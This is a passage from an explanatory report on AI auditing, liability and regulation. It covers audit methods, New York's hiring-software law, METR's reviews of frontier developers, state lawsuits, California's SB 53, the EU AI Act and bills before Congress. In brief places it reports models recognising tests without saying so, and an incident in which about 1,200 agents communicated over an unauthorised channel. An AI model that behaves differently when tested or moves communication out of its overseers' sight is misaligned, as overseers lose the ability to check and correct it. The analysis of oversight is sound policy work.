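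Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model reports that it gave a dangerous dose 3 times in 10,000 test questions about children's medicines. An auditor asks the same model 1,000 different questions and gets 4 dangerous answers. At the developer's rate, she would get 0.3 on average, and the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 3,800. The developer's figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model answers her questions. She needs the developer's records to find out whether it wrote easier questions, used a grader that missed errors or left out a bad result.

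### An internal audit in five stages

An auditor can work for the developer, as long as she did not help build the model. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for such audits that draws on aerospace, medicine and accounting. The paper illustrates the procedure with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

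The auditors begin with scoping, where they establish what the product is for, whom it might affect and which of the company's principles apply to it. The product team hands over its requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's social effects. They barely examine the software at this stage.

In the mapping stage, auditors record who built which part, interview those people and start a list of the ways the product could fail. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The photo booth might not work for customers who smile differently, including some autistic people.

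In the next stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents the engineers should already have written, such as model cards and datasheets. In the photo booth example, about 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, which gives the auditors a reason to test the system on older faces. If documents are missing, the auditors can make the team write them. These documents should carry the date they were actually written, so that nobody mistakes them for records from the time of the decision.

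The auditors do most of their testing only after this, using inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list. They rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead with more varied training data and the automatic trigger switched off by default, while the company might delay or cancel the child abuse screening tool. The auditors keep a file that would let someone reconstruct the main decisions later.

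The order of the stages makes it easy to notice a listed danger that has no test. An audit of this kind should have exposed the missing test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Internal auditors can also see training data and unfinished models early enough to stop a launch.

Internal auditors share the company's interests, however, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, and the company can use an audit to manage its reputation. The two examples are hypothetical, so they do not show that a company would give up a profitable product on its auditors' advice. Twitter is a real example, though less was at stake. Its own team and independent researchers both found that its software for cropping photographs favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most image previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

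### What outsiders can learn from outputs alone

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial products that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They had no access to the code or training data, so they submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and counted the mistakes. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

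Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the next year and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same rate, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
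| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This suggests that publicity worked, but five companies are a small sample. Nobody had tested those two the first time, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used.

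*Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up study, found that the gaps between groups in Amazon's and Microsoft's products were smallest in gender classification, the task that earlier audits had publicised. Companies may fix problems in the tasks that auditors test and neglect other tasks.

The debate later moved from accuracy to whether anyone should use these products at all. The objection to police surveillance applied even to a product that made no errors. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender.

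Testing a model's outputs is cheap and doesn't require the company's consent. But an outsider who sees only outputs cannot audit a model that the company uses internally or find out what the company knew.

### Access to the model and to the company

An auditor with more access can check other kinds of claims. In the pharmacy case, these might include the following:

| What the auditor can see | A claim she can check | What she still cannot establish |
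|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The assistant gives a dangerous dose in at most 3 of 10,000 answers | What the developer knew before release |
| The model's internals | The model behaves no better when it recognises a test | Whether managers acted on the results |
| Records and staff | The developer delayed the release until a filter worked | How the model will answer questions nobody has tried |

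An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model without its filters, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and examine its activations. None of this makes the model readable, and the auditor could only partly check the developer's claim about whether it recognises tests. But an auditor who saw only the model's answers would miss signs that it recognises a test without saying so, which Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6's activations.

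A model's opacity matters least when the claim is about the developer's own conduct. Suppose the developer says its staff followed up all 1,000 serious warnings they received before release. The auditor picks 50 at random and reads the files. If the staff had ignored 100 of the warnings, the chance that her sample would include none of those 100 is less than 1%. This works only if the list of warnings is complete, so she should also ask engineers, in private, which warnings they remember giving.

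*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines four levels of assurance by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and the proposal calls for the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an audit of a frontier developer still depends partly on the developer's honesty.

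### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began requiring audits of some of the software employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must check the software for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have withheld a bad result. Wright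 and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The fines cannot exceed $1,500 a day for each violation, but a published audit that shows bias could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, and those lawsuits could cost far more.

The published audits are often hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 they could find up to November 2024. The main figure in each is an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but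 the New York law sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

Missing data can make even a good ratio meaningless. Suppose 50 more women applied in this example without stating their sex. If the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be (40 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5, or 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Some information on race or sex was missing from 83% of the audits. Where the auditors disclosed how many applicants this affected, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

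Some auditors used invented data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Another declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for most applicants.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify how an auditor should get access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The law also puts the duty on employers, who usually lease the software, so the employer and its auditor may be unable to see the training data or the model.

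Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

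The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors won't solve null compliance, but the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would also stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

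### Reviews of frontier developers

Audits of the leading developers are mostly voluntary, and the companies have negotiated the terms individually. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. In a 2025 pilot, METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and questioned key employees (METR, 2025).

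Two METR reviews in early 2026 probably led Anthropic to change what it told the public. In March, METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to revise the public version to match the later one. In May, METR (2026) expected similar revisions to a section on AI systems that do AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

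Auditors' access has not grown steadily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would not have known it existed.

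Anthropic gave METR extensive confidential data to review another section of the same report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An audit should let an outsider see much of the company's evidence and publish any disagreement, as METR did here. However, the review appeared almost four months after the date it covered, which is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

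In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks of their internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", which could let METR look for evidence instead of having to request it.

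Government institutes have mostly tested models and safeguards, and their findings have led to quick fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attack using these flaws worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to versions of OpenAI's models with some protections removed, sent the company more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. SecureBio's check of GPT-6.2 Astra also led OpenAI to change the model before release.

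Developers evidently find it easier to fix a specific fault than to act on a judgement about overall risk. Broader reviews can still matter later, because a company that has read METR's view of its warning threshold can't claim that nobody raised the question.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for money or future work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report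 that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment combined several changes, so its results don't show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging the safety of a frontier model, which few organisations are qualified to do. But AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor.

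Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want a body to check the auditors, like the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The 17 problems the comptroller found show why auditors' work needs to be checked.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring its models to business customers. Readers of Accenture's findings should know about this partnership, though it doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient.

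A company's board or trustees could also appoint the auditor. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not. An auditor appointed by the trust would have less reason to please the managers whose decisions were under review.

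### Trade secrets and empty reassurance

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from auditors. Anyone who stole a model's weights could use the model without its safeguards, and training methods are valuable to rivals. Auditors can also be targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

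Accountants and security testers handle similar secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. For its November review, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove confidential information, but kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. This compromise is sensible because readers at least know when something important is missing.

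It is harder to stop companies from presenting a narrow audit as a general assurance of safety. New York's audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. METR's reviews of Anthropic concern sabotage and other catastrophic risks, so the pharmacy would learn nothing from them about children's doses. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to also cover ordinary errors and harms such as addiction and self-harm. One auditor is unlikely to have all the necessary expertise, so a developer might need a team that includes pharmacists and psychologists.

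The standards also need to be precise. If a developer promises only that its model is "safe for families", an auditor can neither confirm nor refute it. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. An auditor of the pharmacy's assistant might report that pharmacists found 3 dangerous answers when a named version was asked 10,000 questions about children's medicines with the filter on. The auditor would add that the result no longer applies once the developer changes the model or the pharmacy changes the filter.

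## How records and promises become enforceable

A developer can ignore an audit finding or its own published policy unless someone can enforce it. Who can do that depends on whether the law treats the developer's words as a contract, an advertisement, a compulsory filing or evidence in a lawsuit.

### Promises a company can take back

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead would help nobody. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It separated what it would do by itself from what it recommends for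 the whole industry, and promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) quotes one of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry from the July 2026 version: developers of systems with some capacity for independent action and subterfuge should have a strong argument that those systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. The recommendation does not bind any developer.

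In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and the statement said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Kaplan's argument is coherent, and it matches what the racing models predict. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and won praise for it, so the promise was always worth less than it seemed. To its credit, the company later delayed training its next model, although no commitment required it to.

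If the answer to competition is a rule for all developers, Anthropic's critics can reasonably ask which rule it wants. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

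American courts usually enforce a promise only if someone gave something in return for it, and the public gives nothing in return for a policy on a website. But a business customer such as the pharmacy chain could insist on a contract in which the developer guarantees that its model gives a dangerous dose in at most 3 of 10,000 answers to an agreed set of questions. If an auditor then found 40, the pharmacy could claim for breach of contract without proving that anyone had been careless. The father and his daughter usually could not enforce that contract because they are not parties to it.

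The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that developers' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

### When a safety claim counts as an advertisement

A company can face legal consequences for its public claims even if it promised nothing to anyone in particular. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue over claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that a customer was harmed. A model's opacity is hardly an obstacle, because they can compare the claim with the evidence behind it without explaining how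 the model works.

A company's factual claim can be unlawful simply because the company had no evidence for it. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas applied similar principles to Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000, and the state thought the figure was probably wrong. Supporting such a claim would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, by the rule of three. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises.

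On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that the complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides. The state wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

The eight suits that followed on 14 October came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products. The states object to particular claims, including:

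- that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable";
- that the app is suitable for children from the age of 12 or 13;
- that OpenAI would devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research.

The computing pledge is the easiest to check, since OpenAI should have records of how it used its machines. However, breaking a promise is not necessarily deception. The states may have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or that it let people think it was keeping the pledge when it wasn't. Probably few parents chose a chatbot because of the pledge, either. The age rating is a better target because parents rely on such ratings and OpenAI should have had tests to support it. The phrase "trustworthy and reliable" is so vague that a court may dismiss it as ordinary sales talk.

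Penalties under these laws depend on how a court counts violations. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million that a jury ordered Meta to pay there represents at least 75,000 violations. Counting one misleading advertisement as a single violation would lead to a trivial fine, while counting every child who used the product could bankrupt a small developer.

Deception law punishes false claims about a product, not the product's danger. A developer can therefore comply either by testing its model and reporting the results honestly or by claiming less. Its lawyers will often prefer to claim less, because a precise figure is much easier to disprove than a slogan. That could make system cards less informative. The substantiation rule helps only after a company has made a factual claim.

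On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and uses the company leaders' own warnings about the dangers of AI as evidence. To sue under the best known of these laws, a private plaintiff must normally have lost money or property, which could be difficult for an advocacy group to prove. A judge may also doubt that a general law on business practices allows a court to halt a whole field of research. If the suit succeeded because of those warnings, other executives would have a reason not to warn the public.

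### Official investigations

Investigators can demand documents that journalists and outside researchers cannot get. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida opened inquiries after the Hugging Face break-in.

Investigators need compulsory powers because outsiders know so little about the incident. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything public about it comes from OpenAI's report, a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers, a Hugging Face blog post, and a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The METR and Redwood report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated itself. OpenAI has disclosed that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over their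 unauthorised channel. With such powers, investigators could also demand the records behind its staff's advice to let the test continue.

The investigators' powers differ. A Senate subcommittee can demand documents and question executives in public, but it cannot fine anyone. The FTC can demand documents before it sues. For a first deception offence, it can usually obtain only an order to stop, and refunds for consumers have been harder to win since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. If the company later breaks the order, it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so the FTC has the most power over companies already under an order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first offence.

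### American laws on publishing and reporting

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to alert an authority that can help. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

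New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended act is much closer to California's. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires an outside audit every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary from before the governor signed the bill, calls this requirement "first-of-its-kind".

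| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes |

All three laws make the developer's own framework binding, but only until the developer changes it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California has the same rule. A developer could therefore abandon a promise to pause, much as Anthropic did, and still comply by publishing the new version and its reasons. The laws do stop a company from ignoring a promise it still advertises.

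The fines are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the worked case about commercial incentives, running a test and waiting two weeks cost a firm $6 million. If the firm had promised that test in its framework, it would still save $5 million by skipping the test and paying the maximum fine for one violation. The publicity might cost it more than the fine.

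These laws also don't cover most of the harms that have led to lawsuits. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain routes to that harm, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without ever testing its model on questions about children's medicines. Singhal points out that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The Illinois law also gives injured people no right to sue under it.

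Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents used a channel their developer had not authorised, but OpenAI's lawyers and the state could easily disagree about whether that was deception and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

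### Protecting the people who warn

A developer's staff usually learn about a broken promise long before a regulator does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep those who use it informed about what happens next.

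An employee who sues must prove that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees who dispute a dismissal, because the employer has most of the documents and can nearly always find some fault with a person's work.

But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who discovered the same danger by chance might not qualify. An employee who warned that a model gave adult doses to children would not qualify, because that danger falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. California's general law for employees who report suspected illegal conduct might protect her, but only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law.

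### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones if a model poses "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger the stricter duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them fail, and must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU lawmakers have postponed the act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education, to December 2027 at the earliest.

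A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't must show this another way. Both have the same duty to comply, which makes the code harder to abandon than a company's own policy.

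The EU also defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does, including the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. The code gives developers 10 days to make a first report of a death their model was involved in and 15 days for serious harm to health. If the girl in the pharmacy case lived in Europe, her time in hospital could count. But the developer would have to hear about it first, which is another reason for the developer to require deployers to pass on such reports.

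The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Testing and waiting cost $6 million in the worked case, so a developer that skipped the test would expect to lose more than it saved if the chance of that fine were above 0.4%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, particularly for a first offence, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

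Singhal raises a more basic objection to all these regimes, arguing that safety means keeping risk at a level society will tolerate, whereas a developer's framework only keeps a model within limits the developer has set. A company can therefore follow its framework fully while the system around the model remains dangerous. The criticism applies well to California, which doesn't check whether a framework is good enough, but less well to the EU, where the Commission can decide that a developer's precautions fall short. Singhal also wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did, which would make the reports more useful to a court.

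### Standards as evidence of care

Courts can give a voluntary standard legal effect without new legislation. Kierans and colleagues argue that because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, a document such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, can already carry weight in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could ask why a developer ignored freely available advice. *Operational Agency* argues that such standards can also help the defence, because documented adherence to NIST's framework or to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, creates "a strong presumption of reasonableness", though it does not settle the case.

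These standards should give developers less protection than that. Even when a company has complied with a compulsory safety rule, a jury can normally still find that a careful company would have done more. NIST's framework and the ISO standard deal mainly with how a company organises its work, including how it identifies and measures risks, and they set no maximum rate for dangerous answers. The developer of the pharmacy's model could follow every step, record that the model gave a dangerous dose in 30 of 10,000 answers, and release it anyway. A jury should treat adherence to the standards as good evidence that the company looked for problems, and then consider what the company did about the ones it found.

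Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify good practice and offer a cap on liability in return, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power. A cap would attract companies, but it would also weaken their reason to prevent the largest disasters. The exchange makes sense only if the certifier inspects the work closely enough to make up for that weaker incentive.

### Shifting the burden of proof

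Under ordinary negligence rules, missing records often help the developer, because the injured person has to prove the case. If a company destroyed evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit, the court may let a jury assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company, but this does not apply to tests the company never ran.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes that courts presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If a customer removed the safeguards from a model it accessed through an API, some liability would shift from the developer to the customer. When several companies contributed to the harm, each would have to show that it should not pay, as polluters must under US toxic-waste cleanup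 law.

Singhal's version applies only to developers that choose to remain closed. They would be responsible for every reported effect of their models unless they could show that the model did not cause it. A developer that registered its training and operating practices with a public authority would instead be judged against a recognised standard.

Presumptions matter most when there is no evidence. In an earlier example, proper testing would have reduced the rate of dangerous doses from 5 to 3 in 10,000, so carelessness caused 40% of the injuries. If the developer's records establish those rates, the developer wins on causation even if it bears the burden of proof, because 60% of the injuries would have happened anyway. Without records, it cannot show this and loses. This gives the developer a reason to run a test that it might prefer to avoid under present law.

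The proposal in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* is the better of the two because a company could not rebut the presumption with paperwork alone and would have to defend its design against safer alternatives. Singhal's proposal goes too far by covering every reported effect, since anyone can report anything, and a company may have no way to disprove a claim about a conversation it never stored. The value of his reward for registering also depends on the standard the authority applies. Publishing its methods in full should not leave a developer that sold a dangerous model better off than a secretive one that sold a safe model.

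The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, would create federal claims against developers for defective design and failure to warn, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In some cases a court could infer a design defect without direct proof, which is similar to Ramakrishnan's inference from a malfunction. The EU's new product liability rules already contain presumptions of this kind.

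### Shields for developers that comply

Other proposals would reward documentation by limiting what developers have to pay. The clearest example is the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill separate from the law the state passed. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill. In May 2026 the state senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, where bills often go no further.

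The bill requires only that the documents exist, so a careless developer could publish an accurate account of weak precautions and still qualify. It defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. This gives companies the least reason to be careful about the worst accidents, because a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of damage could owe all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. Supporters can fairly say that no company can insure itself against unlimited liability for a catastrophe, and that a single clear rule is better than fifty.

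Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, has a narrower aim. It would limit developers' liability for tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use if the developers disclose how the tools work and where they fail. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bargain as "transparency as the price of limited liability". A radiologist can act on a published error rate, but the bill rewards disclosure even when that rate is unacceptable, and the patient who loses the right to sue the developer probably never saw it.

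Brundage and colleagues describe a safe harbour for developers that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. These developers could receive a lower penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases. America's Environmental Protection Agency has had a similar policy for decades. It can waive the punitive part of a fine but usually keeps the part equal to the money the company saved by breaking the rule, so that companies do not profit from violations. This is a better model than SB 3444 because a company has to fix the violation to benefit, and forgiving a fine does not take compensation away from an injured person.

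### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, none of the main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks the models | What developers must meet |
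|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on developers' own documents, but requires more of developers than California's SB 53 does. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, an article in its favour, licensed organisations would judge whether each very large developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify that the company followed it. Judging adequacy would address the main weakness of SB 53, under which a company can comply with the law even if its framework is poor. But much would depend on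 who chooses and pays the organisations that do the judging. The July version of the Act, since revised, allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At the maximum rate, a developer that ignored a duty for three months could owe about $90 million, more than most tests would cost.

The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, which would put the burden on them before anyone is hurt. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already works. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Licensing rewards real precaution if the examiners understand the models and are willing to refuse approval. If they are short of staff or under pressure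 to approve, a licence may become a formality that a developer later cites to a jury in its defence.

The SAFE AI Act does the most to link care with liability. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, regardless of what the companies had published. This liability provision appears to fit Hugging Face's situation closely. The bill would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as saying developers should be able "to show they’ve done their homework" before wide use. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start,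 but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

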